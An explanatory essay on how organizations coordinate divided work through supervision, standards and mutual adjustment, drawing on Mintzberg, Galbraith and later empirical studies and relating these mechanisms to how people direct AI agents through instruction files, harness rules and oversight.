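# Coordination by standardization and by direct supervision, from human organizations to AI agents

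## Five ways of coordinating divided work

An organization that divides its work among several people has to fit the pieces back together. Organization researchers call this coordination, and the basic ways of achieving it coordinating mechanisms. One is direct supervision, in which somebody gives instructions, watches the work and corrects it. Another is standardization, in which the organization uses a procedure, a specification or required training to decide things before the work starts, so that fewer instructions are needed. Each can replace the other up to a point, and how far is an old question in management. People who use AI agents now face a version of it. They can watch an agent and correct it as it goes, write down beforehand what it should do, or build the rules into the software around it.

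Early writers on management tended to focus on one coordinating mechanism at a time. Henri Fayol, who first set down his ideas in 1916, was mostly concerned with formal authority and who reports to whom. In the United States, Frederick Taylor prescribed the movements of pig-iron handlers and coal shovelers. Both overlooked the unofficial dealings among workers, but a 1939 account of experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant drew attention to how much of the work these dealings coordinated. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University in Montreal, combined these ideas into a list of five mechanisms in *The Structuring of Organizations* (1979). He worked from roughly 300 articles and book extracts, so his list is a synthesis of other people's research and shares its weaknesses.

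### The pottery studio

Mintzberg introduces the mechanisms with an invented firm. Ms. Raku makes pots alone in her basement, where she wedges the clay and forms, tools, glazes and fires the pots. Coordination is no trouble because she does everything herself. When orders pile up, she hires Miss Bisque to wedge clay and prepare glazes, and the two coordinate by talking to each other. She then hires three assistants from the local pottery school who already know what to do, and the five still manage to coordinate their work.

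Problems begin when two more assistants join. Miss Bisque trips over a pail of glaze and breaks five pots. Ms. Raku opens the kiln and finds that somebody has glazed all the hanging planters fuchsia by mistake. Mintzberg points out that seven people form 21 pairs, each a possible channel of communication. The number of channels among n people is n(n − 1)/2, so two people have one, five have ten and twenty would have 190. Ms. Raku makes Miss Bisque the studio manager, with the full-time job of supervising the five producers.

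As the firm grows, a work-study analyst splits production into four assembly lines, on which each person does one task and follows standard instructions. Years later the company, by now called Ceramico, has separate divisions for consumer, building and industrial products. Ms. Raku coordinates them by checking every quarter whether they have met their budgeted profit and growth, and she lets the division chiefs decide how to meet those targets.

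The fable proves nothing, but it shows every mechanism in use, each adopted because the previous arrangement no longer worked.

### The mechanisms defined

In mutual adjustment, the people who do the work coordinate it by communicating informally, and they keep control of it. Two people paddling a canoe coordinate this way.

Under direct supervision, one person takes responsibility for the work of others, gives them instructions and monitors what they do. Mintzberg's example is the quarterback in American football. The eleven players have very different jobs and no time to coordinate among themselves, so the quarterback calls the plays.

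Standardization coordinates work before it begins. Mintzberg borrows the explanation from James March and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that once the program for the work contains the coordination, "the need for continuing communication is correspondingly reduced". A standard here is any rule, template, specification or required training that fixes part of the work in advance. Mintzberg distinguishes three kinds of standard by what they fix.

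Standardization of work processes specifies the steps workers follow. A toy maker who packs assembly instructions in the box standardizes the parent's work in this way. Such standards vary widely in how much they leave open. Mintzberg once watched a bakery worker ladle filling into pie crusts passing on a turntable, thousands of times a day, with nothing to decide. A purchasing agent who must collect three bids on any order over $10,000 also works under a process standard, but can otherwise buy as he sees fit.

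Standardization of outputs specifies the result of the work but not the method. At the pottery, the wedger must supply clay in four-pound lumps but can decide how to prepare it. The thrower at the wheel can then rely on each lump to make a pot of a certain size without discussing it with the wedger.

Standardization of skills specifies the training of the people who do the work. A surgeon and an anesthetist removing an appendix hardly need to speak, because each knows from training what the other will do. Mintzberg adds that an observer of a single open-heart operation, apparently on an ordinary day, recorded almost no informal communication between the surgeons and the anesthetist over several hours.

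Mintzberg later added a sixth mechanism, standardization of norms. Members of an organization absorb a common set of beliefs and can then be trusted to act on them with few other controls. His examples include religious movements and the traditional Israeli kibbutz. The distinction between this mechanism and standardization of skills was never very firm. *Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980), a short version of the theory, still groups indoctrination with training.

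### A rough order, and two qualifications

Mintzberg arranges the mechanisms by how complicated the work is. A small group coordinates informally, through mutual adjustment. When the group grows too large for that, a supervisor takes over. As the work itself becomes more complicated, the organization turns to standards. It prefers to standardize the process, which is feasible when tasks are simple and routine. If it cannot specify the process, it standardizes the output, and if it cannot specify the output either, it standardizes skills. When none of these standards works, the organization returns to mutual adjustment. The moon landing project employed thousands of specialists, but at the outset nobody could say exactly what needed doing, so the specialists had to adapt to one another as they found out.

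The thresholds are loose. Mintzberg suggests that a pottery studio needs a supervisor beyond five or six people, but he also cites coal-mining groups of up to 41 men that worked effectively. Some field evidence supports the two ends of the order. In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared American firms in three industries. Container firms, whose surroundings were simple and stable, relied on supervision and standards, while plastics firms, in a more complex and changeable business, favored mutual adjustment. Food companies fell in between. But comparing different firms cannot show that any one firm moves through the stages in turn, and Mintzberg himself complains that too much of the research measures at a single point in time. Jay Galbraith, from whom Mintzberg adapted part of the scheme, puts rules before hierarchy.

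Mintzberg qualifies the order. He calls the mechanisms only "somewhat substitutable", so an organization can replace one with another within limits. He also thinks that most organizations mix all five, even if they rely mainly on one. Even in the most automated factory, machines break down, employees fail to show up and schedules change at the last minute, and somebody has to step in. He cites the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada as a warning. According to the account he quotes, the power grid was fully automatic but lacked an effective override, and the organizations that ran its separate parts had almost no links to one another.

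Fred Emery and Eric Trist, who studied work groups at the Tavistock Institute in London, had argued in 1960 that a group is effective only when it manages its own coordination, and that managers should handle its relations with the outside world. Mintzberg replies in a footnote that some units must rely on mutual adjustment, but that every unit uses some direct supervision. He does little to demonstrate this second claim, but if it is true, even very good standards could not bring supervision down to zero.

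### Who writes the standards

Analysts, rather than supervisors, generally write standards. Mintzberg calls these analysts the technostructure. They stand outside the line of command and design the work of others without doing it themselves. Work-study engineers standardize processes. Planners, schedulers, accountants and quality-control engineers standardize outputs. Trainers and recruiters standardize skills, although most training takes place before people join the organization. Researchers measure the written part of this standardization as formalization, the degree to which rules, procedures and job descriptions govern the work.

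Mintzberg notes that standards take control away from line managers as well as workers. When a supervisor replaces mutual adjustment, workers lose some control over their work to the supervisor. The supervisor then loses some of that control to an analyst when the analyst's standard replaces the supervisor's instructions. The top of the organization keeps its formal power, but Mintzberg wrote in 1980 that informal power flows to the analysts. Analysts mostly coordinate their own work by talking to one another, even though they write standards for others.

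According to the 1980 article, the more a unit relies on standards of any kind, the larger it can be, because its members need less direct supervision and one manager can oversee more of them. Mutual adjustment, by contrast, keeps groups small.

### Coordination and control

Suppose the wedger sends five-pound lumps to a thrower who needs four-pound ones. If nobody told her the right weight, this is a failure of coordination, and watching her or docking her pay would not have prevented it. If she knew but could not be bothered, it is a failure of control, which means getting people to comply with what the organization has decided.

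The literature often blurs control and coordination. Mintzberg writes that his mechanisms concern control and communication as much as coordination, and he quotes a 1965 remark that control and coordination had turned out "to be the same in principle". Zapala (2025), in *Designing for Balance*, a master's thesis that compares several schools of organization design, finds that the field usually treats the two as synonyms or as a matched pair. Zeng, Grøgaard and Björkman, in *Navigating MNE control and coordination*, make a similar complaint about a decade of research on multinational companies.

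*The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012), which reviews research on alliances between firms, more cleanly separates coordination, the alignment of the partners' actions, from cooperation, which depends on the alignment of their interests. Partners who cheat or shirk have failed to cooperate, and the usual remedies include monitoring and contracts. But partners who want the same thing still have to divide the work and fit the parts together, and they can do this badly even in good faith. In these terms, control guards against failures of cooperation.

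The distinction between control and coordination also applies to software agents, without any assumption about what they want. It is a control problem when an agent breaks a rule it was given, and a coordination problem when two agents each follow their own rules exactly but produce halves of a program that do not fit together. Most real practices address both problems to some extent. For example, the person who checks an agent's work may catch either kind of fault, though the remedies differ.

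### AI agents and their possible counterparts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reading the results. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the instructions and tools and runs the model's tool calls. At each step the model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Instructions, earlier steps and tool results all take up room in the window, and information outside it can affect the next step only if the model learned it in training. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a standing text, like a staff handbook, that the harness gives the agent anew each time it starts work.

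Some rules do not depend on the agent's reading of a text. The harness can force steps into a fixed order, block an action, or reject any result that does not match an output schema, a machine-checkable description of the form an output must take. Training also gives the model trained dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way without instruction.

Designers of multi-agent systems have independently arrived at some of Mintzberg's distinctions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) lists three structures from older work on distributed problem solving: agents address one another directly, a designated agent mediates, or all of them use a shared blackboard. Direct messages and blackboards resemble mutual adjustment, and the designated agent resembles a supervisor if it does more than pass messages along. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent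 Systems* (2025) contrasts hierarchies, in which higher agents assign tasks and lower ones report back, with norms and protocols that set each role's obligations and permissions in advance. This is nearly the same as the contrast between direct supervision and standardization. For people in charge of agents, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) separates direct command, which assigns explicit tasks, from supervision, which monitors the agent and corrects it, but Mintzberg's direct supervision includes both.

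The table pairs each mechanism with its most plausible counterpart. Every row is a hypothesis, and the last column gives a reason it might fail.

| Mechanism | Human example | Candidate counterpart for AI agents | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment | Two people in a canoe | Agents that message one another or share a workspace | Each agent knows of the others only what reaches its context window |
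| Direct supervision | A quarterback calling plays | A person or a lead agent who instructs, watches and corrects | The agent may work faster than a person can follow |
| Standardization of work processes | Toy assembly instructions | Instruction files; workflows that software enforces | An agent can disregard a file but not a blocked action, so these may be two different mechanisms |
| Standardization of outputs | Four-pound lumps of clay | Output schemas, specifications, tests | A result can pass the check and still be wrong |
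| Standardization of skills | Surgeon and anesthetist | Abilities that the model acquires in training | The organization using the model seldom chose the training |
| Standardization of norms | A religious movement | Trained dispositions | A disposition may not hold in situations unlike those in training |

Supervision and standardization differ here mainly in timing. The same sentence is supervision when someone types it to an agent mid-task to correct what it has just done, and a standard when someone saved it in an instruction file before the task began. An instruction file fits its place in the table only loosely, since people can put steps, output requirements and general values into one document.

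Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, gives deeper reasons for caution, calling groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Agents divide work and hand it over as people do, but they rely on prompts, memory, schemas, tools and permissions where human organizations rely on employment, trust and professional identity. A reviewer agent reviews because its role, prompt and permissions lead it to, and it has no professional standing to lose. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organization and also ran real agents on work such as software repair and legal review. Forms copied from human organizations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information. Liu's theory of these losses is built into the simulation, so the runs with real agents are more interesting.

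Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are more hopeful about borrowing from organization theory, but they too want the principles adapted. One of their reasons, which bears directly on the table, is that agents keep to an assigned role with only limited consistency over a long exchange. A human player such as a quarterback, by contrast, remembers his role for the whole game.

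Evidence to settle the matter is still scarce, partly because the usual tests of AI leave out the organization. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) take rules, authority, monitoring and mutual adjustment from organization theory, including Mintzberg's work, and ask what agents face when they work inside a firm. In their example, a clerk must correct employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people's memories, and some of the sources conflict. They used a language model to code the papers behind 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that 118, or 23 percent, claimed to include at least one of six organizational conditions, such as dependence on other people's work or on their authority to decide. Among benchmarks published in 2026, the share was 33 percent. Authority,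 where it was included, most often took the form of a written policy, and work with colleagues was nearly absent.

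## How exceptions limit both rules and supervisors

An exception is a case that a standard does not cover or covers wrongly. Somebody has to decide how to handle it, usually a supervisor, whose time is limited. From the late 1950s, several American researchers built a theory of organization around this limit. They asked how many decisions people have to make while the work is under way, and whether they have time to make them. Unlike Mintzberg's list of mechanisms, their theory can be used to calculate when a rule can replace a supervisor.

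### Programs

James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that much of what people do at work consists of running programs, their term for ready-made responses to familiar situations. When the alarm sounds in a fire station, the crew carries out a program it learned long before, without debating whether to leave. A program can have branches for different circumstances, and it can prescribe a result instead of steps.

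March and Simon distinguished coordination by plan, which relies on arrangements people make in advance, from coordination by feedback, in which people pass on new information as the work proceeds. They expected organizations to rely on plans where conditions are stable and on feedback where they are not. Direct supervision and mutual adjustment both count as feedback. The encyclopedia entry *Coordination* points out that people must also communicate to establish and maintain plans.

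March and Simon's *Organizations* drew on 1950s industry, where much of the work was repetitive. In *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues analyzed later research with citation data and text mining and found that scholars still use the book's concepts.

### Three kinds of interdependence

The sociologist James Thompson took up the distinction in *Organizations in Action* (1967) and tried to match forms of coordination to the ways units depend on one another.

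| Interdependence | How the units are related | Example | Matching coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | They share resources or contribute to the same whole, but pass no work to each other | Branches of a bank | Standardization |
| Sequential | One unit's output is the next unit's input | Stations on an assembly line | Plans and schedules |
| Reciprocal | Each unit's output comes back to it by way of the other | An airline's flight operations and its maintenance crews | Mutual adjustment |

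Thompson thought that standardization requires the least communication and the fewest decisions, and mutual adjustment the most. Organizations should therefore keep mutual adjustment within small groups. His propositions on grouping, listed in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), follow this logic. Organizations first put reciprocally interdependent jobs together in local groups, then sequentially interdependent ones, and only then group similar jobs to make standardization easier. If similar jobs end up scattered across the organization, it covers them with common rules and adds liaison staff between the groups and whoever writes the rules, so even standardization needs some people to maintain it.

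Thompson's scheme has been more popular than it deserves. Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, observe that most students know his book only through references to it, so its typologies get more attention than its arguments. The match between interdependence and coordination is also looser than the table suggests. Malone and Crowston (1993), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, give the example of three workers who need the same machine. The workers could take turns in order of arrival, keep to time slots, bid for the machine, or ask a manager to decide each time. Either a rule or a supervisor can therefore handle the same pooled dependence, and Thompson's categories do not help in choosing between them.

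Nor do the categories measure anything. Reciprocal interdependence ranks above sequential, and sequential above pooled, but Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, complain that nobody can tell by how much. They propose an index of how far one unit depends on another:

D = (F² + B²) / (R² + B² + F²)

F stands for the outcomes that the other unit alone controls, B for those that depend on the two units matching their actions, and R for those the unit controls itself. The index, D, runs from 0, for complete independence, to 1. In one of Victor and Blackburn's examples, a sales manager and a credit manager each have F = 3, R = 6 and no B, so D is 0.2 for both. They agree about an order from a reliable customer but clash over one from a doubtful customer, even though D is the same in both cases. Thompson had assumed that conflict rises with interdependence. If Victor and Blackburn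 are right, two units may need a boss to settle their disputes even when they depend on each other little.

The more recent *The Role of Interdependence in the Microfoundations of Organization Design* criticizes the classic work for assuming that managers understand the task almost perfectly before they design the organization. People who write rules need much the same understanding, and where they lack it, their rules will leave exceptions.

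### Galbraith's sequence

Jay Galbraith made exceptions central to the theory in a 1974 article. He began by claiming that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must process while doing it. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information the task requires and the information the organization already has. He imagined a large organization with too many specialists for them all to talk to each other.

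Such an organization starts with rules. People can decide in advance how to respond to situations they foresee, so nobody needs to discuss them when they arise. Employees refer unforeseen situations to a manager, or to a manager's manager if several departments are affected. The hierarchy supplements the rules. It works well as long as exceptions are rare, but as uncertainty grows, employees refer more of them upward and wait longer for decisions. The organization then turns to goals. A group that designs an aircraft wing might get a weight limit and a delivery date, and settle everything else itself. It needs to consult a manager only if it expects to exceed the limit or miss the date.

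Goals also fail when groups miss or revise their targets so often that managers again face more exceptions than they can handle. Galbraith offered four remedies. Slack and self-contained tasks reduce the number of exceptions that need a decision, while information systems and lateral relations increase the organization's capacity to deal with them.

Slack means lowering the demands on the organization with later deadlines, bigger budgets or larger stocks. A late delivery of parts is not an emergency if the warehouse holds a week's supply. However, slack leaves stock and capacity idle, and customers wait longer or pay more.

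The organization creates self-contained tasks by giving each group all the people and equipment it needs for its own product or customer, so the groups have less to settle with one another. However, this duplicates equipment and loses economies of scale. A group that needs an expert only occasionally must also either keep one underemployed or make do with a generalist.

Information systems give managers fuller and more recent information, so they can decide faster and revise plans more often. These systems require spending on equipment and on staff to collect and interpret the data.

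Lateral relations let people at the same level settle a matter without sending it up the hierarchy. The simplest form is a conversation between the two people concerned. More elaborate forms include liaison roles, task forces and permanent teams. The most elaborate is a matrix structure, in which some employees answer to two bosses. Lateral relations take up people's time in meetings, and the organization must pay any full-time coordinators.

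Galbraith warned that an organization that chooses none of the four strategies gets slack anyway, because its deadlines slip and its costs overrun. This is probably the most useful point in the article, since it means that an overloaded hierarchy can go unnoticed for a long time while everything takes longer than it should.

Galbraith supported his argument with no measurements, but a mathematical model of computer networks offers a parallel. Malone and Crowston describe work by Bernardo Huberman and colleagues on processors that pass tasks to less busy ones. When any processor could trade with any other, the network became unstable beyond a certain size, 21 processors in a typical example. When the processors formed clusters that traded mostly among themselves, the network remained stable at any size but took a long time to settle. A few lateral links between clusters removed the delay.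 Although processors differ from departments, the clusters resemble Galbraith's self-contained groups, and the links resemble his lateral relations.

Galbraith and Mintzberg put the methods of coordination in different orders because they describe different changes. Mintzberg follows an organization as it grows and its work becomes more complicated, so he starts with two people talking informally, then moves to supervision, then to standards, and finally back to informal talk. Galbraith starts with a large organization whose work becomes more uncertain, so he puts rules first.

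In Mintzberg's pottery, the supervisor directs everyone until standards replace most of that supervision, while in Galbraith's organization she handles cases the rules don't cover. Mintzberg allows for this second role in *Structure in Fives*, as a way "to override the rigidities of standardization".

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the two accounts fit together. Clerks in a store's refund office handle N = 200 requests a day, and their supervisor has C = 400 minutes a day to spend on them. Following every request closely, at s = 10 minutes each, would take N·s = 2,000 minutes a day, so the office would need five supervisors.

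The office writes a rule instead. Clerks refund any undamaged item returned within 30 days with a receipt, refuse anything older, and refer whatever the rule does not settle to the supervisor. Let e be the share of requests they refer. Each referral takes her h = 20 minutes, longer than before because she has not followed the case from the start, so her load is now N·e·h. With e at 5 percent, this is 200 minutes, half her day. At 15 percent it is 600 minutes, more than her full day. She reaches her limit when N·e·h = C, which gives e = 400/4,000, or 10 percent.

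Beyond that limit, the rule still takes less supervisor time than close supervision as long as e·h is less than s, which here holds until clerks refer half of all requests. At 15 percent, the office needs one and a half supervisors, compared with five without the rule. A manager who sees only that the supervisor cannot keep up might scrap a rule that saves the work of three and a half supervisors.

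In practice she will struggle before e reaches 10 percent, because exceptions do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 20 minutes, then by a textbook queueing formula, the average wait for her attention is 10 minutes when e is 5 percent and 90 minutes when e is 9 percent.

Galbraith's remedies reduce either the number of exceptions that reach the supervisor or the time she spends on each. Suppose e is 15 percent, so that clerks refer 30 requests a day. A computer system that shows her each customer's history might cut h to 13 minutes and her load to 390 minutes. Or the store could use slack and pay doubtful claims under $20 without review. If this removes 10 of the 30 exceptions, her load falls to 400 minutes, but the store loses some money on claims it should have refused. Clerks could instead settle those 10 cases in pairs. If each case takes a pair 20 minutes,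 the clerks spend 400 minutes to save 200 of hers, which makes sense only if her time is worth more than twice theirs.

Suppose writing the rule also takes F = 3,600 minutes, or nine of the supervisor's days. The rule saves s − e·h minutes per request, so the office recovers this time after F/(s − e·h) requests.

| Share of requests referred | Supervisor's load per day | Saving per request | Requests needed to recover the writing cost |
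|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 minutes | 9 minutes | 400 |
| 10% | 400 minutes | 8 minutes | 450 |
| 15% | 600 minutes | 7 minutes | 515 |
| 50% | 2,000 minutes | none | never |

The office gets through 400 requests in two days, so the effort of writing the rule hardly matters here. It would matter a great deal for a task that comes up twice a month, or for a rule that soon goes out of date. If the store changed its terms so often that the rule needed a complete rewrite every 300 requests, the rule would never save as much effort as it took to write. Economic analyses of law make a similar comparison between having a legislature spell out a rule once and leaving courts to work out each case.

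### Exceptions that nobody notices

So far the clerks have referred every exception, but they can be relied on to do so only when the rule doesn't cover the case. It doesn't cover a customer who brings back a gift without a receipt, so the clerk asks. Now suppose a customer returns an undamaged heater with a receipt after two weeks, but the manufacturer has recalled that model. The clerk follows the rule, pays the refund and puts the heater back on the shelf. The rule was wrong for this case, but it applied, so nothing prompted her to ask anyone.

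Let u be the share of all requests that are exceptions nobody notices, on top of the 5 percent that clerks refer. Let L be the average loss from each, in minutes of work to put it right. The expected loss per request is u·L, and it cancels the rule's saving when

u = (s − e·h) / L

If L is 900 minutes, the time it might take to trace the heater's next buyer and deal with the consequences, then u = 9/900, or 1 percent, which is two requests a day. At that rate, the clerks catch 10 of the office's 12 daily exceptions, and the two they miss take up 1,800 minutes, exactly the time the rule saved. If they miss half as many, the rule still saves time, but the office needs 800 requests instead of 400 to recover the time spent writing it.

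The result depends heavily on L, the time lost to each missed exception. If L were only 90 minutes, the clerks could miss ten times as many exceptions before the saving disappeared. The calculation also assumes that close supervision catches every exception. If the supervisor would have missed half a percent of requests herself, the break-even point rises to 1.5 percent. Allowing for both points, a rule can replace close supervision of work where missed exceptions waste a lot of time only if the worker recognizes when the rule does not fit. The same is true of an AI agent working from an instruction file.

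Clerks must also recognize ordinary cases and avoid referring them to the supervisor. If they refer a further 6 percent of requests that turn out to be routine, and each still takes 20 minutes, the supervisor's load rises from 200 to 440 minutes, which is over her limit. Thompson expected this caution. In his propositions, as Nickols lists them, people avoid using discretion when they doubt their own knowledge, and more so when they think a mistake would be serious.

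Other propositions on the list suggest that people may not speak up when a rule fails. Organizations that coordinate by rules judge units by how closely they follow those rules, and people who can choose what to report are tempted to report successes and hide failures. A clerk judged this way has little reason to mention that a rule gave a bad answer.

The supervisor can't see the problem in her own records, which show e but not u. If referrals fall from 5 percent to 4, the rule may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped noticing some exceptions. She could use her spare 200 minutes a day to check 20 of the 190 requests that nobody referred. If those 190 include two missed exceptions, she would find one about every five days. Even if she always caught it in time to prevent the loss, the checks would take 200 minutes a day and save about 190. Without them, though, the store would not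 find out about a recalled heater until a customer was using it.

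## Whether rules replaced supervisors in human organizations

In the refund office example, the rule saved the supervisor's time because we assumed that clerks would follow it without being watched. Researchers have looked for the same effect in real organizations. Some compared how units with different tasks coordinate their work, while others asked whether a supervisor makes less difference to people who have clear rules. They found that rules are often associated with good work, but they found much less evidence that rules make supervision unnecessary.

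### Employment offices

Much of this research took place in American government offices that find people jobs and pay unemployment benefits. Andrew Van de Ven and Andre Delbecq started in 1974 with a study of 120 work units in one agency. The difficulty and variability of a unit's tasks predicted whether it used fixed procedures, group work or something in between.

*Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) compared how 197 units used rules and plans, supervisors, and groups. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules and the hierarchy, and more on meetings and conversations between colleagues. Communication also increased with interdependence, as Daft and Lengel (1986) note, and meetings increased most. Larger units used rules more.

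The result for size comes closest to showing that rules reduce the need for supervisors. A work unit in this research is one supervisor and everyone who reports to them, so the supervisor of a larger unit oversees more people. Mintzberg would say that rules made the larger units manageable. But supervisors with too many people to watch may have used rules only because they had no alternative, in which case the rules may not have worked as well as supervision.

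Under greater uncertainty, both rules and supervisors gave way to coordination among colleagues, so the result doesn't look like a swap between the two. Drazin and Van de Ven (1984), in *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, found something similar in a larger sample of 629 units from 60 offices in California and Wisconsin. Supervisors and staff filled in questionnaires in 1975 and 1978, and office records showed each unit's output per full-time position. For each extra point of task uncertainty, a unit's standardization score fell by 0.56 points, while its staff's expertise rose by 0.73 and their verbal communication by 0.48. Employees' discretion, meaning how much they decided for themselves, rose by 0.21. The supervisor's discretion fell by only 0.09, which may be chance. The largest changes were in rules and expertise, so in Mintzberg's terms the units mostly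 replaced one kind of standardization with another.

The units probably did not make this trade themselves. Drazin and Van de Ven argue that staff higher up the organization usually set procedures, job descriptions and hiring requirements, while each unit decides matters such as how much its people talk.

Drazin and Van de Ven tested whether units did worse when their coordination did not match their tasks. They first tested one feature at a time, in 22 analyses of efficiency and job satisfaction. The feature's effect depended on task uncertainty in only one analysis, which is about what chance would produce. Standardization had no detectable effect on efficiency, however uncertain the tasks were.

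They then compared whole patterns. For each level of uncertainty, they took the average profile of the most efficient units as the ideal and measured how far every other unit was from it:

D = √Σ(xₛ − iₛ)²

Here xₛ is the unit's score on feature s, iₛ is the ideal score, and the sum runs over eleven features. The table shows the ideal profiles on five of these features, in standard deviations above or below the average unit.

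| Feature | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | +0.45 | +0.09 | −0.48 |
| Staff expertise | −0.22 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Supervisor's discretion | +0.03 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Employees' discretion | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| Verbal communication | −0.28 | 0.00 | +0.23 |

In the most efficient units, supervisors had the most discretion when uncertainty was moderate. Galbraith's model could explain this, because a moderate number of exceptions keeps a supervisor busy and a large number overwhelms her. However, the differences in discretion were only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and Drazin and Van de Ven had predicted that supervisors' discretion would decline steadily as uncertainty rose.

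Distance from the ideal correlated −0.25 with efficiency and −0.14 with job satisfaction. Leaving out the efficient units that had supplied the ideals hardly changed the correlations. Mismatched units tended to do worse, but mismatch accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in efficiency and 2 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

In *Testing the Organizational Assessment Model of Work Unit Design*, Gresov, Drazin and Van de Ven (1985) got stronger results from the same offices. They dropped the middle third of units ranked by uncertainty and took their ideals from the most satisfied units instead of the most efficient. Distance from the ideal correlated −0.50 with satisfaction and −0.31 with efficiency. The efficiency correlation is more trustworthy, although it comes from only 114 units, because efficiency was measured from office records. Satisfaction was measured with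 the same questionnaires as coordination, so people unhappy at work may have given gloomier answers about everything.

A footnote in the paper weakens the case further. Satisfied units with certain tasks differed significantly from those with uncertain tasks on only four of twelve features: standardization, employees' discretion, and written and verbal communication. When Gresov and colleagues measured distance on those four features alone, the correlation with satisfaction weakened to −0.17. Most of the apparent effect of mismatch on satisfaction therefore came from features that satisfied units shared whatever their tasks, and these units may simply have been better run.

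In *Exploring Fit and Misfit with Multiple Contingencies* (1989), Gresov examined the tasks of 529 units and their dependence on other units. When these two factors required different designs, a unit could not match both. Such units were more likely to have a poorly matched design and to perform worse.

### Standards that need conversation

Design and manufacturing departments often have no common supervisor close enough to the work to settle their disputes. Paul Adler's *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* (1995) examines how they coordinate, using development projects at nine printed circuit board operations and four that made hydraulic tubing for aircraft. Adler identified twelve mechanisms: standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams, each with one version used before the project, one during design and one during manufacturing.

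For example, a standard for the design phase might list the hole sizes that the factory can drill. If a designer needs a different size, she can talk to a manufacturing engineer, and if the whole product is unfamiliar, the departments can design it as a team. Adler proposed that the choice among these methods depends on novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the problem of fitting the product to the factory is. The timing depends on how much of the problem people can solve by analysis before production, because the rest has to wait until the factory tries to make the part. Adler derived this scheme from the cases, so they illustrate it but do not test it.

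In Adler's scheme, standards do not replace supervisors. They mainly reduce the need for the two departments to talk to each other, and when a standard is inadequate, the departments talk more.

Routines may not replace as much conversation as they seem to. Jody Gittell's hospital study, *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* (2002), found that routines improved performance by strengthening communication and working relationships among staff, whereas organization theorists had expected them to replace interaction. One possible reason is that a shared routine lets a nurse and a physical therapist skip the obvious questions and discuss what is unusual about a patient.

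### Substitutes for leadership

In *Substitutes for Leadership* (1978), Steven Kerr and John Jermier proposed the best-known theory of how organizations do without supervision. Earlier studies had found only weak correlations between what leaders did and how their subordinates performed. Kerr and Jermier suggested that many people already get what a leader would provide from other sources. They named thirteen features that might explain this. Garger, Jacques and Filippelli-DiManna describe each one in *Substitutes for Leadership in Learning Environments*.

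| Where the feature lies | Features |
|---|---|
| Worker | Ability, training and experience; professional orientation; need for independence; indifference to the organization's rewards |
| Task | Clear and routine work; feedback from the task itself; work that is satisfying in its own right |
| Organization | Formalization; inflexible rules; close-knit work groups; advice from specialist staff; rewards outside the leader's control; physical distance from the leader |

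Several of Mintzberg's mechanisms appear here. Formalization and inflexible rules largely standardize the process, training standardizes skills, and members of a close-knit group can adjust to one another. Other features, such as a supervisor being 200 miles away, only weaken the leader's influence and do nothing to help the worker. Kerr and Jermier called these neutralizers, to distinguish them from true substitutes, and Howell, Dorfman and Kerr (1986) later fitted both into a broader classification of how circumstances alter a leader's effect.

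An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an office counts how many of every 100 refund requests its clerks handle correctly.

| Situation | Loose supervision | Close supervision | Gain from close supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Rules help but do not substitute | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| Rules substitute | 85 | 87 | 2 |
| No rules, supervisor too far away to influence the clerks | 60 | 62 | 2 |

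In the second row, clerks with rules do better, but they still lose 20 correct cases if the supervisor stops watching. In the third row, the office can withdraw close supervision and its clerks still get 85 cases right. Withdrawing it costs just as little when the supervisor is too far away to matter, but then the clerks get only 60 right. Statisticians usually separate these cases with a regression:

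Y = a + bS + cR + dSR

Suppose Y = a + bS + cR + dSR, where Y is performance, S is the amount of supervision and R is the strength of the rules. An extra unit of supervision then improves performance by b + dR. If c is positive, rules predict performance too. But rules can substitute for useful supervision only if d is negative, so that supervision matters less as rules get stronger. A neutralizer also has a negative d, but its c is zero because it doesn't predict performance itself.

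Studies that report support for the theory often show only a positive c. *The impact of substitutes for leadership on job satisfaction and performance* reports a survey of 130 Chinese knowledge workers in which seven of the thirteen features had positive effects on satisfaction and performance. Sheridan and colleagues (1984) called nurses' education, group cohesion and work technology substitutes for the head nurse's leadership because they affected job performance directly and indirectly. Neither result shows that the knowledge workers or nurses needed their supervisors less.

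Podsakoff, Niehoff and colleagues (1993), in *Do substitutes for leadership really substitute for leadership?*, tested the theory directly. They thought poor questionnaires might explain earlier failures, so they wrote a new one with 74 items, tried it on 372 working MBA students, and then surveyed 612 employees of three organizations. Many of the theory's thirteen features predicted performance, attitudes and how well people understood their roles, but few changed the effect of the leader's behavior in the way the theory required.

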